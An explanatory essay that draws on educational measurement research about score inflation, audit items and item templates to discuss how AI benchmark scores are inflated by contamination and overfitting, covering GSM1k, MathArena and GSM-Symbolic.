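# Test designs from education that resist gaming, and their use in AI evaluation

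## How tests are gamed, and what a resistant design must do

Gaming a test means raising the score without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Some people try to do this wherever scores matter, such as when schools track what pupils learn, universities select students, or licensing bodies decide who may practise medicine or law. Specialists in educational measurement, the field that designs tests of knowledge and skill and studies what their scores mean, have spent decades trying to prevent gaming or at least detect it. AI developers now have the same problem because they also rank their systems by test scores.

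### A test is a sample

A test covers only a small part of what it is meant to measure. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the main US professional body for educational measurement, defines a test as a procedure that obtains and scores a "systematic sample" of someone's behaviour in a given domain. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008), a testing researcher at Harvard, gives the example of a magazine publisher who wants interns with strong vocabularies. A typical adolescent knows far too many words to ask about, so the publisher picks 40. The publisher needs words like "feckless", which some applicants know and others don't, because very rare words and common ones like "carpet" wouldn't distinguish between applicants.

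The publisher tests interns on those 40 words only to estimate how many of the thousands of others they know. The result is informative only to the extent that people who know more of the 40 also know more of the rest.

A test's construct is the ability or knowledge it is meant to measure, in this case the strength of an applicant's vocabulary. Reliability is how consistent a score would be across different questions, examiners or sittings. If the publisher swaps "feckless" for the equally difficult "parsimonious", the average score over many applicants stays the same, but some individuals score higher and others lower. A bad night's sleep has a similar effect on individual scores. A reliable measurement can still be inaccurate, as with a bathroom scale that always reads too high by the same amount.

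Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. It is a property of the conclusion, not the test, so measurement specialists object to the phrase "a valid test". A good final exam in statistics supports conclusions about how well a student knows statistics, but provides relatively little evidence about their mathematics in general.

Suppose someone gets hold of the 40 words and teaches their meanings to every applicant just before the test. Scores go up, vocabularies hardly change, and the publisher ends up hiring whoever paid the most attention to the lesson. This is score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the gain in the ability they are meant to measure. The words were well chosen and the applicants do now know them, but knowing them no longer indicates that an applicant knows other words.

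In 1951, E. F. Lindquist, one of the founders of standardised achievement testing, warned that the behaviour a widely used test measures tends to become the real objective of teaching (quoted in Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*). Two later, more general statements of the problem are better known. Campbell's law holds that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, trace the theory of score inflation to this law. Goodhart's law, in its original version, holds that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (reproduced in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's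 Law*).

Pressure to raise scores can inflate them even without formal sanctions. According to Koretz, the first empirical study to identify score inflation took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced none of the tangible sanctions that US schools later attached to scores.

### Two lists of weights

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) provides a framework for describing exactly what goes wrong when a test is gamed, and *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) gives a shorter version. The framework splits performance into "performance elements", a deliberately vague term for anything that contributes to a test score or to the conclusion drawn from it, such as solving a linear equation or being at ease with multiple-choice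 questions. A test is then a list of elements with a weight on each, and the conclusion is a second list with its own weights.

Call the score ζ, and let it be any function f of a student's performance π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on across the elements. The effective test weight of element i is the partial derivative

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

which is the rate at which the score moves when performance on that element changes and performance on all the others stays the same. This can differ a good deal from what the test's official plan suggests. One of the two authors examined a test on which coordinate geometry carried far more weight than the state's content standards warranted, because the algebra questions kept using it incidentally.

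Each element on the other list has an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion. Comparing the two lists sorts the elements into three groups. The first group matters to the conclusion and appears on the test. The second matters but never appears on the test, and for a broad subject this group is necessarily very large. The third affects the score but has no bearing on the conclusion, such as the habit of always drawing graphs with a positive slope.

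Suppose a subject has ten equally important elements, but the test covers only two of them.

| | Elements 1 and 2 | Elements 3 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test weight of each | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inference weight of each | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Class performance, first year | 50 | 50 |
| Class performance, second year | 80 | 50 |

In the first year the class scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50. Its mastery of the whole subject, using the inference weights, is also 50, so the score is exactly right even though the test omits 80% of the subject.

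Then the teacher works out what is on the test and drills elements 1 and 2, which raises performance on them to 80 each. In the second year the score is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 80 = 80, and mastery is 0.1 × (80 + 80) + 0.1 × (8 × 50) = 56. The score has risen by 30 points and mastery by 6, so 24 points of the gain are inflation. The outcome could easily be worse, since drilling takes time from something else. If performance on each of the other eight elements fell by 7.5 points, the class would know no more of the subject overall than before, but its score would still be up by 30.

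With fixed weights, inflation is the sum over all elements of (test weight − inference weight) × change in performance. Each set of weights here adds up to one, so the sum is zero, whatever the size of the gain, if the two sets match or if performance rises by the same amount on every element. No short test of a broad subject can match the weights exactly. Ordinary low-stakes testing relies on something close to the second condition. Students who are good at one part of a subject are usually good at the others, so a crude sample works well enough until someone has a reason to improve performance on the sampled parts alone.

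The precision of the 24 points is a little misleading, because it depends on inference weights made up for the example. Koretz and Béguin concede that real weights are vague, incomplete and hard to express mathematically. People also disagree about them. Koretz gives the example of an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, at a time when the three had different official mathematics standards. The employer wants the same competence from all of them, whichever standards they studied under. A state official looking only at the state's own standards might find the scores sound while the employer finds them inflated, and each could be right about the skills they care about.

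### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Much test preparation is harmless or beneficial. Koretz sorts it into seven types. In the three that supporters of high-stakes testing hope for, teachers find more effective methods, teach for longer, or work harder along with their pupils. Up to a point, these produce gains that would also show up on any other test and outside school. The other four are reallocation, alignment (matching lessons to official standards, which he calls "just reallocation by another name"), coaching and cheating.

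Reallocation means shifting time and effort towards the material that the test covers, as the teacher in the example did. Some reallocation is desirable, and prompting it is one purpose of testing. If pupils turn out to be bad at basic equations, somebody ought to spend more time on equations. Scores become inflated when the material that gets less time also matters to the conclusion. Each individual result is still accurate, since the class really is at 80 on elements 1 and 2. The error arises only when someone reads the total as a measure of the whole subject.

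Coaching targets details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from the score. The Pythagorean theorem states that the squares of the two short sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square of the longest. Test writers like whole-number answers, and few small right-angled triangles have whole-number sides. One preparation book for the tenth-grade test in Massachusetts therefore advised students to use the "popular Pythagorean ratios" of 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, along with their multiples. A student who has memorised these can see short sides of 6 and 8 and write down 10 without having learned the theorem. The ratios don't help with short sides of 4 and 5, where the answer is the square root of 41.

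So coaching, unlike reallocation, falsifies the result on the tested element itself. Suppose element 1 in the example was the theorem, and the rise from 50 to 80 came entirely from memorised ratios. The score is still 80, but true performance on the theorem has stayed at 50, and the real gain in mastery is 3 points rather than 6.

A little coaching can make scores more accurate. Young children who have never used a machine-read answer sheet should get a few minutes of practice filling in the bubbles, or the test will partly measure their confusion about the answer sheet. Koretz thinks coaching beyond that mostly wastes time or inflates scores.

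Cheating is the simple case, in which someone obtains the answers in advance or alters students' responses afterwards. Ho and Polikoff cite a scandal in Atlanta that ended in racketeering convictions for 11 teachers, and a study of score patterns in Chicago that found about 5% of teachers had probably cheated. Better test security helps prevent cheating, but it does little to stop a teacher from using last year's published test to predict what the next one will cover.

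Reallocation and coaching work because most large tests sample their subject sparsely and in much the same way every year. For instance, a seventh-grade standard in New York required pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10⁴. Koretz reports that five questions tested this standard over four years, and that four of them had pupils pick the largest of four numbers, all with base 10. A pupil can get these right by picking the number with the largest superscript and, in a tie, the one with the largest number in front, without knowing what an exponent is.

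Test makers reuse similar questions because adapting an old question is cheaper than writing a new one, and because teachers and parents protest when a high-stakes test surprises them. Similar questions also remove a source of noise, which makes it easier to compare one year with the next. But this standard way of making scores more consistent also makes them easier to inflate, and Koretz complains that his profession has worked hard on consistency and paid little attention to inflation. He adds that predictability does harm only if teachers notice it and have an effective way to exploit it, though the evidence suggests that many do.

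### The same problem in AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. It might consist of a thousand mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the percentage a model solves. Like the 40 words, the tasks are a sample, and people who read the score want to know how the model will do on other tasks, usually their own.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that produces text. Training usually begins with the network predicting each next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the values slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts and methods of solving problems, and it also memorises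 some passages almost word for word. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high marks more likely.

Test questions, or close variants of them, can get into a model's training data at any of these stages. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Researchers publish a benchmark so that others can use it, people copy the questions and answers into papers, forums and code repositories, and the next large collection of web text used for training includes them. Developers can filter out exact copies fairly easily, but paraphrases and translations are much harder to catch. Contamination affects scores in the same way as a leaked exam paper.

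The subtler forms of gaming also have counterparts in AI evaluation. In one form of reallocation, a developer whose model will face a benchmark of competition mathematics can fill the training data with competition problems. The model does get better at these problems, but a headline about "mathematical reasoning" then overstates what the score supports. Coaching includes training a model on the quirks of one benchmark's question format, or on which answer option tends to be correct. Telling the model where to write its final answer so that the scoring program can find it is closer to having students practice filling in answer bubbles.

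Developers want high scores because customers, investors and journalists use the benchmark results published with new models to decide who is ahead. There is also a less visible pressure inside the companies, where engineers use benchmarks to choose between training methods, data sets and versions of a model, and keep whatever scores best. If they do this often enough, they will favour changes that suit the benchmark over changes that improve the ability it is meant to measure, even if everyone involved is honest. A model can memorise far more than a pupil, but the arithmetic of the two lists applies to both.

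### What a resistant design can do

One approach is to make narrow preparation useless by making it impossible to predict which elements will count or what form the questions will take. Ho and Polikoff describe a proposal by the economist Derek Neal to use two separate tests. One would stay stable from year to year to measure change, and would have no direct consequences for teachers or schools. The other would have consequences, and its content and formats could change substantially every year. This avoids the usual trade-off between consistency and unpredictability because no single test has to provide both. Keeping questions secret and writing new ones for each sitting serve the same aim.

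Alternatively, a designer can accept that people will prepare for the test and try to make preparing equivalent to learning the subject. The economist Eric Hanushek, whom Koretz quotes, suggested a bank of questions large enough to cover all the relevant material, from which each student would get a random selection. Schools could see the bank in advance, because the most practical way to prepare for all of it would be to teach the subject. Random selection from a good enough bank brings the expected test weights into line with the inference weights. Ho and Polikoff are sceptical, because on their reading of the theory no test is simply "worth teaching to" while it remains a predictable sample of what people care about. Hanushek's bank avoids this problem only if it varies the style of its questions as widely as their content, since ten thousand questions about triangles with sides in the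 ratio 3:4:5 would still reward a student who had memorised that ratio. It also relies on the bank being harder to memorise than the subject is to learn, which is likely to be true for a fifteen-year-old but not for a language model.

The remaining option is to let the gaming happen and detect its effect. Koretz and Béguin propose mixing audit items into the ordinary test. These questions avoid the predictable features of the usual ones, so preparation aimed at those features does not help. Some would cover relevant content that the test normally leaves out, like elements 3 to 10 in the example. Others would test the usual content in an unfamiliar style, like the triangle with sides of 4 and 5. If a class improves on the ordinary questions but not on the audit items, that suggests its scores are inflated, and the gap gives a rough idea of how much.

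It is hard to decide when to add audit items. Items included from the first year provide a clean baseline, but test writers have to guess which patterns teachers will later exploit, and teachers may get to know the audit items too. If test writers wait a few years, they can read the preparation books and write items that target those patterns precisely, but by then the ordinary scores may already be inflated, with no way to tell from the test itself by how much.

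## Audit questions, from New York's state tests to AI mathematics benchmarks

Long before anyone proposed putting audit items inside a test, researchers measured score inflation by comparing the trend in scores on a high-stakes test with the trend on a low-stakes test of similar material. If pupils know more mathematics, they should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, including one that nobody prepared them for. In the US, the low-stakes test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey that tests samples of pupils in each state. It covers each subject broadly and teachers rarely prepare pupils for it, although Ho and Polikoff describe it as "low-stakes, but not no-stakes".

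The two tests use different scales, so researchers express each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) describes an extreme case. Fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's NAEP reading scores didn't rise. A gain of that size would move an average pupil past roughly 77% of the pupils in the original year.

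In eighth-grade mathematics, New York's gain on its state test was nearly seven times its gain on NAEP. If NAEP captured the real improvement perfectly, about 85% of the state gain was inflation. That figure is rough, because NAEP doesn't follow New York's standards, and pupils could have made real progress on topics that only the state test covers. But they would have needed to make a great deal of progress on those topics to explain a gap that large.

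Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing*, made a cleaner comparison in a school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year after the switch, then returned to the old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of third-graders, who scored about half a school year lower than third-graders had when it was the official test. Preparation for whichever test was official explains both the fall after the switch and the later pupils' lower scores on the old test. A harder new test would explain only the first result, and pupils making less effort on a test that no longer counted would explain only the second.

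People can still disagree about how closely the results of two tests should match. Shortly after the No Child Left Behind Act made annual state tests the basis for judging schools, the board that governs NAEP asked a panel how to use NAEP to check the state results. The panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should "confirm" growth on a state test, since the tests differ in format, difficulty and other ways. New York's gain would meet that standard. Koretz and Béguin reply that the panel confused the design of the state test with what it is supposed to measure. The question format doesn't matter for its own sake, so if a gain disappears when the format changes, that is a reason to doubt it.

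They accept that separate audit tests have serious weaknesses. NAEP covers only three grades and isn't given every year. Schools may excuse different pupils from each test, and the sample of schools may change. Pupils who know that a test doesn't count may not try hard, but this affects a comparison of trends only if their effort changes over time.

### Putting the audit inside the test

Koretz and Béguin's alternative is a self-monitoring assessment, a high-stakes test with audit items mixed in. The same pupils answer both kinds of question in the same sitting, and as long as they can't tell which is which, they should try equally hard on both.

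Content audit items test material that the ordinary questions leave out, so they can reveal reallocation. Style audit items are meant to reveal coaching. For example, if pupils can solve a multiple-choice problem by eliminating the wrong options, a style audit item might ask for the same mathematics without giving any options.

There is some evidence that style affects performance this much. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of mathematics questions from the GRE, a US test for graduate admissions, in which close variants of a question were generally easier than questions with the same mathematics in a different style. Questions that kept the style but changed the mathematics were harder than either, possibly because the familiar appearance distracted people from the content. This complicates writing audit items, because a question can be hard for reasons that have little to do with whether the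 original score was inflated.

Test writers can find patterns worth auditing by comparing several years of papers and scoring rubrics. Omissions are harder to spot than repetitions, since the writer has to keep in mind everything the test could have covered but didn't. But they matter just as much, because reallocation depends on them.

The placement of audit items matters because test makers compare consecutive years by repeating some questions, known as linking items, in both. If pupils do better on the repeated questions, the test makers count that as growth. If pupils do as well as before on the repeated questions but better on the new ones, the test makers conclude that the new ones were easier and adjust for it.

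This assumes that a repeated question stays equally hard for a pupil of a given ability. When teachers coach for that type of question, it gets easier without pupils knowing any more mathematics, and the adjustment builds the inflation into the scale. Audit items added to the test later will then look harder than they are, because the test makers estimate their difficulty by comparison with questions that coaching has made easier.

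Koretz and Béguin set out five arrangements, which deal with this problem in different ways.

| When the audit items join | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the first year, with the same items each time | Clean baseline, everything on one scale | Writers must guess what teachers will coach, and teachers may learn the audit items |
| From the first year, with several sets in rotation | Clean baseline, and each set is harder to prepare for | Needs more items, and writers still have to guess |
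| After two or more years | Writers can target coaching they have seen | No baseline, so earlier inflation stays hidden |
| Some in the first year and more later | Baseline plus well-aimed items | Takes up space in the test |
| Later, with pupils elsewhere answering both kinds of item | Recovers a baseline after the fact | Expensive, and the other pupils may have a different curriculum or make less effort |

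The last arrangement uses pupils from a place where the high-stakes test doesn't apply, so nobody has coached them. Their answers show how much harder the audit items are to begin with. But these pupils have little reason to try, which seems to affect long written questions most. In one high-school trial that the two authors knew of, most students left the difficult written questions blank. If pupils did the same with audit items, the items would look harder than they are, and the state would underestimate its score inflation.

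Koretz and Béguin think it would be impractical to take the simpler approach of making the whole test unpredictable, without separate audit items, because it would require too many questions and test makers would struggle to link one year's test to the next.

### Estimating inflation from the two kinds of item

Suppose a state includes audit items from the first year, before teachers have had a chance to coach pupils, and checks the results again two years later. The figures are the percentage of questions that pupils answer correctly.

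| | First year | Third year | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary items, repeated in both years | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Audit items | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Gap | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The estimated inflation is 10 points. Using the third year alone would give 15, which includes a 5-point gap that existed at the start because the audit items were slightly harder.

Percentages are a crude measure, because 5 points near the top of the scale represent a bigger change than 5 points in the middle. Koretz and Béguin therefore describe the analysis with a standard model, in which the probability that a pupil gets an item right is

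P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the pupil's proficiency, β is the item's difficulty, α is how sharply the item separates stronger pupils from weaker ones, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly.

With α set to 1 and γ to 0 for simplicity, θ − β is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. For a pupil whose chances of success match the percentages in the table, it rises by 0.69 on the ordinary items and by 0.20 on the audit items. The model gives each pupil only one θ, so real learning should raise θ − β equally on both kinds of item. The model can fit these numbers only if the ordinary items have become 0.49 easier relative to the audit items, so 0.49 is the estimate of inflation on this scale. This estimate will be too low if some of the coaching also helped with the audit items.

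A state that adds audit items only in the third year sees a 15-point gap and can't tell how much of it is inflation. But it can compare groups of pupils who probably received different amounts of coaching. Suppose the gap is 18 points for a heavily coached group and 13 for a lightly coached one. Both groups answered the same questions, so the difficulty of the audit items should affect them about equally, and the extra 5 points suggest more inflation in the heavily coached group. Any inflation common to both groups cancels out in this difference-in-differences comparison, so the actual inflation could be 13 and 8 points, or 5 and 0.

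### The New York pilots

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials of self-monitoring assessments, which Koretz and colleagues ran on New York's mathematics tests in three grades. Earlier research had documented score inflation there, so the team could check whether audit items would detect it. However, teachers had had plenty of time to study the ordinary questions, and there was no clean baseline, so the team had to use differences between groups.

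Accountability rules rewarded schools for getting pupils over the "Proficient" mark, so a school that wanted quick results had good reason to concentrate its test preparation on pupils who had scored just below that mark the year before. The gap between ordinary and audit items was related to being in this group and to school poverty, which earlier studies had also linked to test preparation and score inflation.

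The result for pupils near the pass mark seems more persuasive than the one for poverty. Pupils in poor schools might find unfamiliar questions harder for many reasons, such as weaker reading. It is harder to explain why pupils slightly below an administrative cut-off should have particular trouble with such questions, except by how their schools prepared them.

The audit items worked as expected in many of the trials, but *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports "a number of null findings" and concludes that the design of audit items needs more research. A null finding could mean that the groups had the same amount of inflation, or that the audit items missed the patterns teachers were using. The paper also describes "severe conservative biases" in the trials, which would make any effect look smaller than it was.

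Koretz and Barron had found similarly mixed results in Kentucky years earlier, without purpose-built audit items. They checked whether schools with large gains did relatively worse on new questions than on reused ones, and found no relationship in reading and a modest one in three of four mathematics comparisons. Koretz and Béguin suspect that these results understate the problem, because the new questions were similar enough to the old ones for coaching to help with both.

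### Objections to audit items

Briggs (2010) recommends experiments instead of audit items in *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. Random assignment would help with a finding like the one on poverty, since it would make the coached and uncoached groups alike in other respects. But few states would agree to exempt a random half of their schools from accountability, and states can add audit items to a test they already use.

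Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010), in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, discuss computerised adaptive testing, in which software chooses each question based on the pupil's answers so far. They note that such a test already needs a large pool of varied questions for security, along with a suitable statistical model. A pool like that would also make the test harder to coach for. It would be expensive, which is what put Koretz and Béguin off making the whole test unpredictable, but a testing body that has already paid for the pool might reasonably decide otherwise.

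A more hostile critic, the website Nonpartisan Education, blames high levels of score inflation on lax test security and argues that experiments on coaching have consistently found modest effects. If this is right, the remedy is different, but audit items still detect the inflation, because a pupil who has seen leaked answers will do well on the leaked questions and no better than before on new audit items. The gap between the two doesn't show whether the cause was coaching or cheating.

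The biggest obstacle to using audit items may be political. Everyone in a test-based accountability system wants scores to rise, and in the short run audit items can only leave reported gains unchanged or make them look smaller. Koretz and Béguin conclude that audit items will need either a policy change or an independent body with no stake in higher scores.

### GSM1k, a twin for an AI benchmark

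AI developers have much the same incentive, and an outside company carried out one of the best-known audits of an AI benchmark, GSM8K. This is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A typical problem takes a few steps, such as working out the change due after buying several items at different prices. Developers routinely quoted GSM8K scores as evidence that their models could reason. But the questions and answers were freely available online, and most of them formed an official training set, so a model could have memorised the test problems or been trained on many problems in the same style.

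The data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written to mirror GSM8K. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a later paper on detecting contamination, the two sets match on how often people solve the problems, how many steps the solutions take and how large the answers are. A model that had learned to do school arithmetic should therefore have scored about the same on both.

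*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that the worst models did 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models, Mistral's models and some of Meta's Llama models seemed to have overfitted, meaning that they had adapted to GSM8K in ways that didn't carry over to new problems. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude showed little or no sign of this. In several families, models of different sizes did worse on the new problems, which suggests that the cause was something their developers did, such as the choice of training data.

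Chance alone can't account for the largest gaps. For a model that gets about 80% right on two sets of this size (GSM8K's test portion has 1,319 problems), the gap between its scores has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. A 2-point gap could therefore easily be noise, but an 8-point gap is well outside that margin.

The researchers also looked for memorisation directly. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and that probability tends to be high if the model saw the text many times in training. Models that gave higher probabilities to GSM8K problems also tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* takes this as strong evidence that partial memorisation was one important cause of the gaps. The correlation of about 0.6 is substantial, but it leaves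 most of the variation between models to other causes.

A twin test copies the test weights of the original, including any that were wrong. GSM1k deliberately keeps the content and style of GSM8K, whereas the audit items in New York were supposed to depart from the usual pattern. A model that has learned a trick for GSM8K-style problems can use it on GSM1k too, and score equally well. Similar scores on the two tests are therefore good evidence that a model hadn't just memorised the answers, but they reveal little about coaching on style or how the model would do on other kinds of mathematics.

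These results are now dated, because current models get nearly all problems of this kind right. That leaves little room for a gap, and a small one can be misleading. A fall from 98% to 95% is only 3 points, but it means two and a half times as many mistakes. Scale AI had also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if the best open models passed 95% on it. Once the problems are public, they can get into training data. The system of rotating several audit sets, from educational testing, would also work here. A benchmark's creators could write several twins at the outset and release them one at a time.

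Mathematics competitions produce new questions comparable to the old ones every year, so evaluators don't have to commission them. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) keeps the same format from year to year, and developers often use it as a benchmark. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 exam, which had been online for some time, with their scores on the 2025 exam. They used human contestants' results as a reference in case one exam was harder than the other. They found strong signs that contamination had inflated scores on the 2024 exam, but the best models were still very good at mathematics and did impressively on other new competitions that were harder.

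### When the new questions are just harder

A gap between scores on old and new questions does not always mean that the old scores were inflated. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy was still 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. Overfitting seemed the obvious explanation, because researchers had competed on the same images for years.

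But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the models that scored highest on the old images tended to lose the least on the new ones. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the most recent and heavily tuned models should have lost the most. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that models were sensitive to such small differences.

This makes the GSM1k results harder to interpret, because the strongest models also lost the least there. Slightly harder problems could produce the same pattern, since a strong model could still solve most of them. Comparing models that had similar scores on the old test is more informative. If two models both get 80% on GSM8K, but one gets 79% on GSM1k and the other gets 72%, extra difficulty can't easily explain the 7-point difference, because both models faced the same new problems. The New York pilots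 used the same difference-in-differences method, with groups of pupils instead of models. The link between gaps and memorisation also suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, since harder problems alone wouldn't make a model more likely to reproduce the old ones.

*Excess Separability* points out that a gap could still come from memorisation, imperfect matching, unnoticed extra difficulty or overfitting to GSM8K's surface conventions, and that scores alone can't distinguish these causes. It suggests an easy check on the matching: test whether a simple classifier can tell the two sets apart using superficial features. If the classifier does no better than chance, the sets are well matched on those features, though one could still be harder in ways the features don't capture.

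The paper's main proposal is to compare a model's internal activity while it reads old and new problems. If the activity differs by more than superficial features can explain, the model may be treating the old problems as familiar. A score gap accompanied by such a difference would point towards memorisation. If the activity doesn't differ in this way, harder questions or poor matching between the old and new problems would be more plausible explanations for the gap. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers have released the weights.

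## Generating new questions from templates

People wrote GSM1k's problems by hand, and each further twin would take as much work. Automatic item generation is easier to repeat, because a specialist writes a template once and software turns it into as many questions as a testing body needs. Each candidate can get different numbers, so a leaked answer doesn't help the next candidate. But every question from a template works the same way, so candidates can learn the template instead of the answers.

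### How an item template works

An item template is a question with slots in place of some of its details. *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items* (Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless, 2004) describes how ETS, which runs the GRE, makes one. A specialist starts with an existing question, the parent, which has the right difficulty and separates strong candidates from weak ones well. The specialist works out which features of the parent affect its difficulty and which are incidental, then turns the incidental ones into slots, with rules about what can go in each. Software fills the slots and calculates the right answer. The versions are meant to be interchangeable.

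Suppose the parent question is "A coat costs £80. A shop cuts the price by 25%. What is the new price?" The garment is incidental, but awkward numbers make the arithmetic harder, so the specialist allows only prices that are multiples of £20, from £40 to £200, and discounts that are multiples of 5%, from 10% to 40%. Every answer is then a whole number of pounds. With ten garments, nine prices and seven discounts, the template produces 630 questions.

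| Garment | Price | Discount | Right answer | Answer from subtracting the two numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coat | £80 | 25% | £60 | £55 |
| Scarf | £60 | 20% | £48 | £40 |
| Jacket | £140 | 35% | £91 | £105 |
| Hat | £100 | 35% | £65 | £65 |

The hat question is easier by accident. A pupil who thinks "35% off" means "take away 35" gets it right, because 35% of £100 is £35. Every question with a price of £100 has the same flaw, and these questions make up one in nine of the total, even though they obey all the specialist's rules. Banning that price would fix the problem, but someone has to notice the problem first.

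Templates were useful to ETS because it introduced computerised adaptive tests in the 1990s, and continuous testing by computer needs a lot of questions (Scrams, Mislevy and Sheehan, *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning*, 2002). But ETS limited how many versions could come from one parent, and how many could be in the same pool of questions, in case candidates recognised them. Morley and colleagues give the example of a candidate who learns that if a question mentions jelly beans, the answer is the sum of the two numbers in it. If that rule works for every version, candidates can memorise it instead of the answers.

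### What students carry from one version to the next

Morley and colleagues tested whether this happens in the GRE experiment that Koretz and Béguin cite. They gave 406 undergraduates two tests of 27 questions each. Everyone took the same second test, but the first test varied. For each question on the second test, some students had just seen a close variant, which had the same mathematics with new names, numbers or setting. Others had seen a matched question, which came from the same area of mathematics and was about as hard, but was otherwise unrelated.

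The remaining students had seen a lookalike (an "appearance variant" in the study), which resembled the later question but needed different mathematics. A lookalike for the coat question might be "A shop cuts the price of a coat by 25%, and it now costs £60. What did it cost before?" A student who takes 25% off £60 gets £45, but the right answer is £80.

The researchers divided the second test into three sets of nine questions. These are the average numbers of right answers, adjusted for the students' ability.

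| Students had first seen | Set A | Set B | Set C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close variants | 6.73 | 6.19 | 5.65 |
| Matched questions | 6.92 | 5.72 | 5.23 |
| Lookalikes | 6.32 | 5.04 | 4.83 |

Close variants raised scores by about 5 percentage points on sets B and C, or a little under half a question out of nine, but made no significant difference on set A. Lookalikes lowered scores on all three sets compared with matched questions, although the difference on set C was not quite statistically significant.

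A gain of 5 points is small, but these students had seen each pattern only once and nobody had coached them. Some of them got explanations of the questions they had answered wrongly, which made no significant difference. A preparation company with several months and a collection of old questions could presumably produce a larger gain, but the experiment can't show how much larger, or how much of the 5-point gain was gaming. Morley and colleagues acknowledge that a student who solves a rate problem because they recognise the type from an earlier question is using mathematics.

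Koretz and Béguin see ETS's templates as a deliberate form of the repetition that makes school tests easy to coach for. Morley and colleagues suggest writing templates in pairs that look alike but need different mathematics. Preparation companies might then teach students to tell the two apart, but that would mean teaching the mathematics, which is fine. The experiment only partly supports this suggestion. It shows that lookalikes mislead people, but not whether mixing them with close variants makes a memorised rule less useful, because the averages for close variants combine students who saw lookalikes elsewhere in the first test with students who saw none.

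### Predicting difficulty without a full trial

Testing bodies usually find out how hard a question is by trying it on real candidates. Testing all 630 versions of the coat question this way would use up most of the savings from generating them, so researchers have looked for ways to predict difficulty from a question's features.

One method is to vary the features systematically, measure how much each one affects difficulty, and use the results to estimate the difficulty of other versions. Enright, Morley and Sheehan (1999), in *Items by Design*, studied this with two families of GRE word problems. They wanted the predictions only to supplement data from candidates, so that each trial would need fewer people. Another method is to use one difficulty estimate for every version in a family. This works only if the versions are similar in difficulty, which Scrams and colleagues investigated for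 GRE antonym and analogy questions. In the coat example, the family estimate would be about right for most versions but wrong for those priced at £100.

In the GRE experiment, students got 56% of the set B questions right if they had first seen lookalikes, and 69% of the same questions right if they had first seen close variants. A question's difficulty therefore depends partly on what candidates have seen before, so a template's difficulty estimate can go out of date, just as a linking item's can.

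### GSM-Symbolic

AI researchers adopted templates largely to check for contamination. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, producing 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. Software checked that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers. The researchers read ten versions from each template and later reviewed any question that fewer than two models had solved.

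The researchers tested 25 models and found that scores varied between parallel tests, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. On the original problems, 21 of the models scored towards the high end of their range. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added conditions that affected the answer, such as a third price band in a question about the cost of a phone call. They concluded that the models were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

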